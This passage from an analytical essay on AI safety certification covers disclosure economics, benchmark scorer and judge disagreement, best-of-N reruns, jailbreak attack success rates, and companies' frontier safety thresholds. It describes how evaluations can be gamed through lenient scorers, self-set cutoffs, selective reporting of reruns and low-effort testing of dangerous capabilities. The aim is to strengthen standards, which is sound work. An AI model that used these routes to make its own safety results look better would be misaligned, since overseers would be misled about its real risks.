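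The certificate sells because buyers draw conclusions when it is missing. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that this depends on who orders it. A missing certificate suggests that the seller has something to hide if sellers normally order certificates, but other people can't infer anything about the product from its absence if buyers normally order them.

Celik and Strausz also look at sellers who know only part of the truth about their own products, which is probably the usual situation with AI. They find that a monopoly certifier gets sellers to reveal everything they already know by offering certificates at different prices and letting buyers see which one each seller picked. But the certifier holds back on new testing, because more informative tests appeal especially to sellers of good products, and it has to leave those sellers more of the profit to stop them from choosing the cheaper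 certificates meant for others. In one worked example, it provides no test results at all. They conclude that regulators should push certifiers to test more.

These results assume a monopoly certifier. Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation, though presumably only if buyers notice which certifiers reveal more. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let sellers choose the quality of their products and find that even a single certifier raises quality, although not to the level that fully informed buyers would get.

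There are also reasonable arguments for simple pass/fail certificates. Asseyer and Weksler (2024) show in *Certification Design with Common Values* that a very precise certificate can be so expensive that only some sellers buy it, and buyers then learn nothing definite about the rest. A coarser certificate can reach more products and so give buyers more information overall. Asseyer and Weksler mention that Energy Star, a US label for energy-efficient appliances, covers 96 per cent of the American dishwasher market, while only about half of US municipal bonds have a credit rating. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) make a related argument in *Coarse Grades* and note that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory usually keep exact test results confidential.

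But this argument supports a coarse grade with a common cutoff. The US Environmental Protection Agency sets the Energy Star standard, so a dishwasher maker can't choose its own threshold. If it could, coverage would probably be even higher than 96 per cent, and shoppers could ignore the label.

### When silence looks bad

A more hopeful line of theory considers how buyers interpret a vague claim. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes who may be vague but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible customer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A box without a label is presumably empty. Since the seller gains nothing by being vague, he may as well state the exact number.

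Economists call this process unravelling. Chatbot makers with unsafe rates below the overall average of 10 per cent publish their scores first, because buyers would otherwise assume they were average. The makers who haven't published now average 15 per cent, so those between 10 and 15 have a reason to publish. The remaining makers then average 17.5 per cent, and the process repeats until only the worst maker has nothing to gain by publishing.

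Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, derives the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. When the salesman says that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer infers that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. If readers of AI safety claims reasoned this way, self-set cutoffs would do little harm. Readers would take "below 10 per cent" to mean 10 per cent, so a maker whose result was 1 per cent would be quick to report that figure.

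Unravelling requires statements to be true and checkable afterwards. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. An unsafe rate of 3 per cent is closer to the doctor's claim when the scorer and counting rule are not fixed, even though it looks as checkable as a diamond's weight. A standard that does not specify the scorer therefore weakens unravelling, even if every company publishes its cutoff.

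Publishing also has to cost little. Asseyer and Weksler credit Verrecchia's 1983 work with the result that sellers with relatively poor results withhold them when disclosure is costly. Publishing could hurt an AI company by helping competitors or showing attackers which prompts work.

Readers also need to know that the company has a result to hide. Asseyer and Weksler credit Dye (1985) with showing that bad results stay hidden when some sellers really have no evidence. If half of the makers in the chatbot example have no test result, for reasons unrelated to safety, a tested maker publishes only if its rate is lower than the average buyers assume for silent makers. In equilibrium, that average is 11.7 per cent. Tested makers with higher rates stay silent, and buyers are correct because the silent makers, tested and untested together, do average 11.7 per cent. About 41 per cent of the tested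 makers hide their results. Even if only one maker in ten is untested, roughly the worst quarter of the others can still hide theirs. Requiring every maker to run a test and say that it has done so would prevent this, even without a common cutoff.

The buyer's scepticism matters most, and the buyer in Milgrom's model is extremely sceptical. A hardware chain manager who sees "passed" in a brochure may take it as good news without questioning it.

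Grossman suggests a warranty as a substitute for quality claims that buyers can't check. If a company promises to pay for every fall its detector misses, it has a reason to make a detector that misses few, and with full compensation the buyer doesn't need to know the miss rate. This works when both sides can see that something went wrong and the seller can afford to pay. A warranty would be much harder to apply to a language model that helped someone make a weapon.

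### Choosing an easy test in private

The model in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) is the closest to the situation under AI standards because it lets a seller both choose the test and withhold the result. The seller picks a test privately, before knowing the product's quality. The test may fail to produce a usable result, and since nobody can verify whether it failed, a seller with a bad result can claim to have none. Buyers learn which test the seller chose only if the seller shows them the result.

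The seller ends up with the test that would make buyers think worst of a seller who discloses no result, if they knew the seller had chosen that test. If buyers expect some other test, they think better of silent sellers. A seller can then secretly switch tests, disclose good results, and hide bad ones while benefiting from the buyers' better opinion of silent sellers. Switching stops helping the seller only when no available test would make buyers think worse of silence.

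If simple pass/fail tests are cheaper or more likely to give a usable result, sellers choose them and make them too easy to pass. In the chatbot example with a 50 per cent chance of no usable result, the seller's cutoff is again 11.7 per cent, and chatbots that pass average 5.9 per cent. A chatbot at 11 per cent gets the same label as one at 1 per cent, although it is much closer to the silent group. Buyers' estimates would be more accurate if it failed. Measured by squared error, the most informative single cutoff here is about 7.6 per cent, so a regulator could make the label more informative by setting a common minimum standard that rules out looser cutoffs.

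Better tests don't solve the problem by themselves. As the chance of getting no usable result shrinks, the seller's cutoff loosens, to 15.2 per cent when nine tests in ten work and to 20 per cent when all of them do, at which point everybody passes. With exact scores, the same pressure would have led every seller to publish, so the effect of better tests depends on whether the market reports scores or only passes.

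DeMarzo and colleagues add a point in favour of letting companies choose. If sellers already know something about their quality, those with good news can set themselves apart by picking harder tests. A mandatory common cutoff would remove this option, but a minimum cutoff would not.

Such predictions can depend on what buyers see. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender whose tests often produce no evidence, and who therefore also chooses a pass/fail test. As the tests become more reliable, the threshold only rises or only falls, depending on whether the receiver can see which test the sender chose.

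### Tests that companies can manipulate

The discussion so far has assumed that test results are genuine. But a company might train its chatbot on the test prompts, improving its answers to those prompts but not to others. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask how an approver should design a test when applicants can secretly falsify what it measures, at some cost.

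The best test uses a stricter cutoff than the standard the approver cares about. If a regulator wants unsafe rates of at most 5 per cent, it might announce a cutoff of 3 per cent. Makers at 4 per cent, who deserve to pass, then make their results look better in order to pass, and the regulator accepts this. The test also gives applicants who fall short of the true standard some chance of approval, so they have less to gain by cheating. Giving them that chance would be hard to justify to the public, but the stricter cutoff resembles the safety margins in the EU's code of practice. A company that sets its own cutoff has little commercial reason to add such a margin.

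Process standards have a similar weakness. Camboni and Carnehl compare tests of inputs, such as effort or investment, with tests of output. They find that input tests are fragile because they guarantee nothing about the output. Under the best pass/fail rule in their model, a candidate passes by meeting either a high output threshold or a lower one together with the required input. A fall detector, for instance, could pass by catching 98 per cent of falls, or by catching 95 per cent if its maker also followed an approved risk process. EN 18286 and prEN 18228 set out the process in detail but leave the output threshold, in either case, to the company.

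### Luck and reruns

Even an honest test with a sensible cutoff involves luck, and a company can use this to its advantage by testing more than once. Take a chatbot with a true unsafe rate of 3 per cent and a test of 100 prompts that allows at most one failure. The chance of passing is

0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.19.

If the maker may run the test three times and report only the best run, the maker passes unless all three runs fail. The chance of passing is then 1 − 0.81³, or about 48 per cent when calculated from the unrounded failure rate. With ten runs it is 89 per cent. The cutoff is the same in each case, and the maker can truthfully publish the test report.

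A better chatbot, with a true rate of 1 per cent, passes a single run 74 per cent of the time and the best of three 98 per cent. The extra runs help both chatbots, but the worse one more. If a buyer sees equal numbers of each kind, 79 per cent of those that pass a single run are the better kind. This drops to 67 per cent with the best of three and 53 per cent with the best of ten, barely above the 50 per cent the buyer would get by choosing at random.

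These figures assume that each run draws fresh prompts and that failures are independent. If a maker repeats the same 100 prompts and the same three fail every time, rerunning the test can't improve the score. Real chatbots fall somewhere between these cases, since their answers vary but some prompts are reliably harder than others.

Running a test three times is a good idea if all the results count. Suppose the maker pools the runs, and the chatbot passes if it fails on at most three of the 300 prompts. The chatbot with a true failure rate of 3 per cent now passes only 2 per cent of the time, while the one with a rate of 1 per cent still passes 65 per cent of the time. The test uses the same number of prompts as before, but a pass is far more informative.

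Milgrom's paper covers a version of this problem in which the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's observations, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A buyer who knows how many observations there were can allow for this selection. Similarly, a reader of AI test results needs to know the number of runs. A standard could require companies to report that number without setting a cutoff for them.

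Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, gives a reason for caution about going further and making companies register every test and publish every result. In her model, a company tests a product that is already on sale, and a regulator with higher safety standards decides whether to withdraw it. If the regulator sees every test, the company may stop testing early, because mildly bad results could lead the regulator to withdraw a product the company still considers good enough. If the company can test in private, it keeps testing and reports the results when they are bad enough to convince even the company that the product should be withdrawn.

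When the company and the regulator disagree strongly about safety and the regulator starts out willing to keep the product, private testing leaves both better off. When they disagree only a little, private testing helps the company and harms the regulator, because the company would have tested just as much in public. So a register works best for companies whose standards are already close to the regulator's. For other companies, it may need to come with a minimum amount of testing, so that they can't avoid bad results by testing less.

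### What the models assume and what data could check

Most of these models assume that readers know roughly how quality varies across the market, understand the seller's motives and do the arithmetic correctly. Such readers lose information when companies choose their own cutoffs, but they are not misled on average. Real readers may do worse. For example, a buyer who thinks "passed" means an average of 1 per cent, when every maker has passed and the average is 10 per cent, will buy chatbots they would otherwise have rejected. The theory therefore probably understates the harm to ordinary customers, though it may be about right for regulators and large corporate buyers.

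The models also treat safety as a single quantity and mostly cover one sale. Grossman leaves out repeat customers to make the temptation to hide bad quality as strong as possible. A company that expects to sell to the same hospitals for twenty years, or fears lawsuits, has other reasons to choose a strict cutoff.

Data on scores and cutoffs can help show whether companies fit their cutoffs to their results. If they do, nearly all should pass, with scores just inside their own cutoffs. If they choose cutoffs independently of their results, some should fail, and the passing scores should be more spread out. In the chatbot example, passing scores under an independent cutoff of 10 per cent would be as common near 1 per cent as near 9. Engineers who know a fixed cutoff may stop improving a system once it passes, which could also cause scores to bunch just inside the cutoff, so a reader also needs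 to know whether the cutoff or the result came first.

If the worse products for a given use always have the looser cutoffs, their makers more likely chose those cutoffs for convenience than to suit the context. DeMarzo and colleagues would still expect some of this pattern, because good makers may choose harder tests to show their quality. Banks that calculate their own risks face a similar choice, and their records go back much further than AI companies' records.

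Unravelling predicts that companies that publish nothing have worse systems than those that publish, and outsiders can test this by scoring both groups' systems themselves. If the silent companies' systems are no worse, their silence has some other cause, such as cost, and readers would be wrong to penalise them for it. If companies have been selecting their best runs, the share of favourable results should fall once a rule requires them to register tests in advance, as medicine has done with trials. In Herresthal's model, the number of tests may fall too, so a researcher would have to measure both.

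## Experiments that score the same models under different rules

A simple way to test whether two passing results are equivalent is to keep a model's replies fixed and change only the scoring rules. Any change in the verdict must then come from the rules. Khan and Hadfield-Menell did this with five published safety benchmarks and 13 open models.

The researchers paired the prompts from each of five benchmarks with the scorer from every benchmark, which gives 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so a gap between two scorers can't come from differences in the model's answers.

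The five benchmarks gave different results on the prompts from one of them, ForbiddenQuestions, even though all five take their harm categories from the usage policies of large AI providers. The table shows the average unsafe rate across the models on those prompts, with verdicts under two invented cutoffs.

| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Average unsafe rate | Cutoff of 20% | Cutoff of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
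| ForbiddenQuestions | Any real answer to the question | about 97% | Fail | Fail |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer instead of a refusal | about 45% | Fail | Fail |
| HarmEval | A reply that raises an ethical concern | about 35% | Fail | Pass |
| HEx-PHI | A 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy-breaking help | about 29% | Fail | Pass |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% | Pass | Pass |

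At a cutoff of 20 per cent, only the JailbreakBench scorer yields a pass. At 40 per cent, HarmEval and HEx-PHI do too. Doubling the cutoff therefore changes the verdict under two of the five scorers, while switching from StrongREJECT to JailbreakBench changes it at either cutoff. If a regulator fixed the cutoff at 40 per cent but left the scorer open, the implementer's choice of scorer could still determine the verdict.

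The ForbiddenQuestions scorer is an extreme case. It also labelled nearly everything unsafe on the other prompt sets, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared models. No company would choose it for a safety claim. But results from the other four scorers still range from 12 to 45 per cent, and a company could defend using any of them. A hardware chain could reasonably pick JailbreakBench if it worries about customers getting usable instructions for something dangerous, or HarmEval if it worries about embarrassing screenshots.

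### Whether scorers matter more than prompts

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also measured how much a model's unsafe rate varies when either the scorer or the prompts change. The median standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed.

The statistical support for that gap is weak. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models. A one-sided test, which only checks for a gap in the expected direction, gave p = 0.05, and a two-sided test would give about 0.1. Several of the models are also modified copies of the same few originals, so they provide less evidence than 13 unrelated models would. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive, which seems right. Scorers clearly matter a lot, but it is less clear that they matter more than prompts.

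When the prompts changed, the JailbreakBench scorer's results moved by 0.056 on average, while those of HarmEval and StrongREJECT moved by about 0.14. One scorer's results therefore can't be converted to another's just by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points, which would work only if all scorers moved equally.

The prompts also affect how much the scorers disagree. The scorers disagreed least on the StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench prompts, which were picked for having specific, checkable answers, and most on the HarmEval prompts, which had been filtered for toxic wording. A standards committee could therefore make claims more comparable by choosing clear-cut prompts, but the test would then leave out unclear cases, such as the customer who asks about bleach and descaler.

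Khan and Hadfield-Menell found recurring patterns in the replies that divided the scorers most. In one, a model explains in general terms how a data breach can expose private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only steps that someone could follow. In another, the model refuses a sensitive request but then discusses the topic at length. A scorer with a broad rubric may flag this reply despite the refusal.

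Because the design treats each scorer as one unit, and HarmEval and JailbreakBench differ in both judge and rubric, these data can't be used to tell how much of the gap comes from each. The models are also a limited sample. The four standard ones are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other nine are modified variants, three of them modified to stop the model from refusing. The gap between scorer and prompt effects was narrower for the standard models, and it may be narrower still for the strongest commercial systems if these refuse more consistently. But newer models tend to give longer and more hedged replies, which are the kind scorers disagree on.

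### Rankings and kinds of harm

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ranked the 13 models under each combination, from 1 for the least safe to 13 for the safest.

The ranking was stable at both ends. Google's Gemma-2 always placed between 11th and 13th, and two of the models modified to stop refusing always placed between 1st and 4th. Positions in the middle often changed with the prompts and scorer. One model specialised in finance moved across nine positions, and another finance model and a medical one each moved across six. This instability matters because a bank might well choose between two finance models based on their safety scores, while few buyers need a benchmark to avoid a model stripped of its refusals.

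Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the kind of harm. If the category "privacy" means the same thing in two benchmarks, they should rank the models similarly on it. Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For comparison, they calculated how closely each benchmark's privacy ranking matched its own rankings for other harms.

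Privacy rankings from different benchmarks had a correlation of 0.29, while privacy and other harms within the same benchmark had a correlation of 0.69. A benchmark's privacy ranking was therefore more like its rankings for other harms than like another benchmark's privacy ranking. The same was true of political campaigning (0.37 against 0.76) and the category for hate, harassment and violence (0.39 against 0.72).

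Fraud scored higher between benchmarks (0.84) than within them (0.81). Adult content, physical harm and economic harm also scored higher between benchmarks, but by less than 0.01 each. Illegal activity, malware and financial advice scored slightly lower. The differences are small because a model that is lax about fraud is usually lax about malware too, so almost any two rankings are similar. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name only and call this part exploratory.

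A standard can therefore more safely leave "passed a test for fraud" loosely defined than "passed a test for privacy". If two companies each picked their own privacy benchmark, they might not even agree on which of them has the more careful chatbot.

### Judges that make different mistakes on different systems

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for meaningfully comparing two unsafe rates. They write about tests in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful replies, but the conditions apply more widely. The tests must aim to measure comparable quantities (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

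Judge error is a failure of measurement validity. In one paper's example, two equally safe systems score 46 and 60 per cent, so a cutoff of 50 per cent would pass one and fail the other. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both systems.

A tester who knows the error rates can undo the damage. Writing *m* for the measured rate, the formula from the first section rearranges to

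α = (*m* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for the system at 46 per cent and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for the one at 60 per cent. The tester needs separate error rates for each system, however, which means paying people to check a sample of each system's replies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely report these rates.

False alarms distort the measured unsafe rate most when the true rate is low. Suppose two hardware chains must both keep their chatbots below an unsafe rate of 5 per cent, but each picks its own judge. The first chatbot's true unsafe rate is 2 per cent. Its judge catches 90 per cent of unsafe replies but wrongly flags 4 per cent of safe ones, so the measured rate is 5.7 per cent and the chatbot fails. The second chatbot's true rate is 5.5 per cent, but its judge catches only 70 per cent of unsafe replies and wrongly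 flags 1 per cent of safe ones. Its measured rate is 4.8 per cent, so it passes even though it is less safe than the first and both chains applied the same cutoff honestly.

Judges do make more errors on some systems than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. They also cite evidence that models acting as judges favour their own output.

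Government testers have measured how often AI judges and people disagree. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. They tested two models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of only answering questions. The agents were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with chances to commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two other models judged the records of these tasks, and people then annotated the same records.

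One judge disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient. For instance, when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification, the human graders failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. In Mandarin Chinese, though, both judges were stricter than the human graders. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Two companies using the same judge may therefore get different amounts of judge error if one tests its agent in English and the other in Telugu.

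The human labels are also imperfect. Annotators sometimes disagreed about the same record, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Part of the gap between judges and people therefore comes from disagreement about what counts as harm. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, later ran a joint test on 12 routine tasks such as employee onboarding, partly to examine such inconsistencies.

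### One attempt or 392

A mismatch in counting rules breaks the condition of conceptual coherence, and a perfect judge doesn't help. If a prompt has a chance *p* of drawing an unsafe reply on any one attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Here is what this does to three chatbots whose prompts all have the same *p*.

| Unsafe replies per attempt | Any in 10 attempts | Any in 50 attempts | Any in 392 attempts |
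|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |

The best chatbot narrowly passes a 5 per cent cutoff at 50 attempts but fails badly at 392. To pass at 392, it could give an unsafe reply no more than about once in 7,600 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two attack methods, which are ways to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89 per cent for the first method and 31 per cent for the second. For the first, they collected 392 replies to each request and had a scoring model pick the most promising one for the judge. They judged only one reply per request for the second. The 89 per cent is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 attempts succeeded, so the comparison can't show which method is stronger.

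The target was Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so neither figure shows how current models would perform. But the same arithmetic applies to any model whose replies vary. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving both methods the same number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a study of 17 attack methods. The attacks were allowed about 50 tries per request, while plain requests, sent without any attack, were allowed only one and succeeded 31 per cent of the time on a small Llama 2 model. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries as well, 83 per cent succeeded at least once. The best attack in the original study had reached 88 per cent. The judges and model settings differed somewhat, so the five-point gap is only approximate, but most of the attack's apparent advantage seems to come from the extra tries.

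Conversion is harder in practice because *p* varies between prompts. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe replies on 20 per cent of single attempts overall. If every prompt fails 20 per cent of the time, practically all of them fail at least once in 49 attempts. If half the prompts fail 40 per cent of the time and the rest never do, only 50 per cent fail at least once in 49 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they reran part of the earlier experiment. Under most of the model settings they tried, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20 per cent, but the rate over 49 attempts varied considerably between settings because the failures were spread differently over the prompts. To convert one rate into the other, a reader needs the results of the individual attempts, which companies and researchers seldom publish.

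In the government exercise, two models tried each of 79 cybersecurity tasks ten times. The first model solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and the second did so on 39. The first model's pass rate is 57 percentage points higher if a task requires at least one success in ten attempts than if it requires ten.

### Test set-ups and answer formats

Companies often put a model inside other software that breaks up tasks, adds tools or checks the answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tests how much this changes safety scores. It runs six leading models from February 2026 on four benchmarks, which measure social bias, truthfulness, refusal of the right requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). With 60,112 scored answers and stronger models, it fills some of the gaps left by the study of small open models.

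The models gave safe answers 75.9 per cent of the time when asked directly. They scored 75.1 per cent when they could work in steps with a few simple tools, and 75.0 per cent when a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. They scored 68.6 per cent under map-reduce, which splits each question into parts and combines the answers. With a hypothetical pass threshold of 70 per cent, the models would pass in the first three set-ups and fail under map-reduce.

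Much of that drop probably comes from the test itself. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split the questions into sub-tasks. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. This recovered 40 to 91 per cent of the loss for four models and none for a fifth, Llama 4.

The effects also varied widely between models. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, so a company can't assume that the average effect of a set-up applies to its own model. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but map-reduce still lowered scores by 5.6 points with that model excluded.

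A separate experiment gave five of the models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the bias benchmark, the pooled safe rate was 94.3 per cent for the multiple-choice version and 99.2 per cent for the open-ended one. Singapore's Litmus service starts from a cutoff of 95 per cent. At that cutoff, GPT-5.2 (90.0) and Llama 4 (94.2) fail the multiple-choice version and the other three models pass, one with exactly 95.0. All five pass the open-ended version.

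On sycophancy, the format even changed which model scored higher. GPT-5.2 led in multiple-choice form with 57 per cent against 42 for Opus 4.6, but Opus led in open-ended form with 75 against 60. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences between formats combine the effects of format and scorer. The two would also change together in practice, since a company that picks a format usually has to pick a scorer to suit it.

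Gringras gives several examples of how small scoring decisions matter:

- Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers. When the program took the last answer in the text as the final one, the model's score on a bias test rose from 76.7 to 93.0 per cent.
- Opus 4.6 under map-reduce scored 69.8 per cent on the multiple-choice benchmarks if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and 74.0 if Gringras excluded them.
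- A word search for refusals put the rate of information leaks in a set-up's intermediate steps at 39 per cent, while a model judge put it at 4. Four of five exploratory findings would have appeared, reversed or looked too large with the word search.

A specification could name the benchmark, the judge and the cutoff, and still leave all of these decisions to the company.

Gringras also asked whether an average over the four benchmarks and four set-ups would be a reliable measure of how safe a model is. The generalizability coefficient, G, answers this kind of question:

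G = variance from lasting differences between models / (that variance + variance from the choice of benchmarks and set-ups).

A value of 1 means that models would keep their positions under other benchmarks and set-ups of the same kind, and 0 means that their positions depend entirely on which ones the tester picked. Gringras found 0.251. The reported variance implies that lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while the choice of tests adds an error of about 4.5 points. On this estimate, a three-point gap between two companies' average scores would mean very little.

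But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.000 (useless) to 0.879 (very good). It rests on only five models, because Gringras had no valid sycophancy results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 0.00, 0.37 and 0.58. The result is a good reason not to base a release decision on one combined score, as Gringras concludes, but it doesn't prove that such scores are worthless. Gringras estimates that tripling the benchmarks to twelve and doubling the set-ups to eight would raise G to only about 0.51.

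None of the three research teams varied the cutoff by itself. Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed whole scorers, Chouldechova and colleagues looked at judges and counting rules, and Gringras changed set-ups, formats and scoring methods. A reader could easily apply a cutoff to their published rates, but the effect would depend entirely on how close the rates are to the chosen cutoff. Varying the threshold inside a scorer would be a better experiment. HEx-PHI counts a score of 4 or 5 as unsafe, and a researcher could count a 3 as well while keeping the judge, rubric and replies fixed. The effect might be modest, since Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that HEx-PHI scores cluster at the two ends of the scale.

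Researchers with no product to sell chose all the rules in these experiments. The results show how much a verdict can change depending on which defensible rules are chosen, but they don't show whether companies use that freedom to their advantage.

### When government institutes test the same model

The government institutes had reason to want matching results, and they could consult each other. In the cybersecurity part of the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, the institutes tested two open models, varying one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing individual tools had no significant effect. Making the replies more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, because one set of tasks was much harder than the other.

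This suggests that a standard does not have to fix every setting for results to be comparable, but the finding only covers the range that the institutes tried. Doubling the models' limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) made almost no difference, but the success rate depended heavily on the limit when it was much smaller. On the easier tasks, one model needed about 125,000 tokens per task to reach a success rate of 50 per cent. If a company allowed only 10,000, the same model would appear far less capable.

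In an earlier pilot, testers who hadn't agreed on the details beforehand got different scores for the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B in late 2024. (The network has since become NAAIMES, according to UK AISI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute.) On school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9 per cent correct, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. After sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, the three teams traced the gap to how their programs extracted the answers and how long they let the model write, and Singapore's figure rose to 96.2.

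On a reading test, the model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The American team let the model reason step by step and spent more time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. All three approaches were legitimate, and the institutes suggested reporting the range of scores.

A company has good reason to put extra work into a test of useful skills, because a higher score looks better. The incentive reverses for tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, where the company passes if its model does badly. A tester who uses basic instructions and a small budget then saves money and gets a more reassuring result.

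## Surveys of developers' danger thresholds and of safety benchmarks

A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities has to decide how much ability is too much. The largest AI companies publish these capability thresholds in safety frameworks. Several wrote their frameworks voluntarily, before California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice called for them.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve cover safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Nine have capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven include a stated intention to bring out a model's full abilities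 during tests.

By METR's count, Magic and xAI set thresholds but don't state an intention to test for their models' full capabilities. METR also notes that both rely on numerical benchmarks more than most other companies do. That may make their thresholds look firmer, but a low score could just mean that the testers made little effort.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve companies in much more detail and rated them less favorably. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

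Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall.

| Group of criteria | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
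| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

Thresholds belong to the group on analysis and evaluation, where a company has the least to learn from its competitors. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. For instance, a company could accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The frameworks tend instead to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Outsiders then can't check whether a capability threshold is in the right place, because they have no stated level of risk to compare it with.

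The two surveys differ most on accountability. METR found accountability mechanisms in all twelve frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven companies a zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Both results can be right, since METR counted any accountability mechanism.

The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria, which come from earlier work by Siméon Campos and colleagues. Campos also co-wrote the assessment, and another team might have chosen different criteria or weights. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that young companies may do worse than industries with decades of practice. The near-absence of measurable risk tolerances is harder to explain by the choice of criteria.

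Developers can write measurable thresholds. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes one for cyberattacks. A model reaches it when it can solve, with 50 per cent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR does not recommend this particular figure, and two companies using this threshold could still pick different challenges. But they would disagree much less than two companies that both promise to avoid "severe" harm.

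### Three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of thresholds at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The cyber thresholds it records have little in common.

| Company and level | What triggers it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No threshold | – |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
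| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful software flaws automatically | Not specified |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carrying out novel attacks given only a broad goal | Not specified |

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm would follow. A model that can take over a medium-sized company's network by itself would probably reach OpenAI's High level. Google DeepMind's wording also requires an estimate of how many more attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do. If criminals already break into such networks cheaply, the additional harm might not be "severe", and the same model would stay below the threshold.

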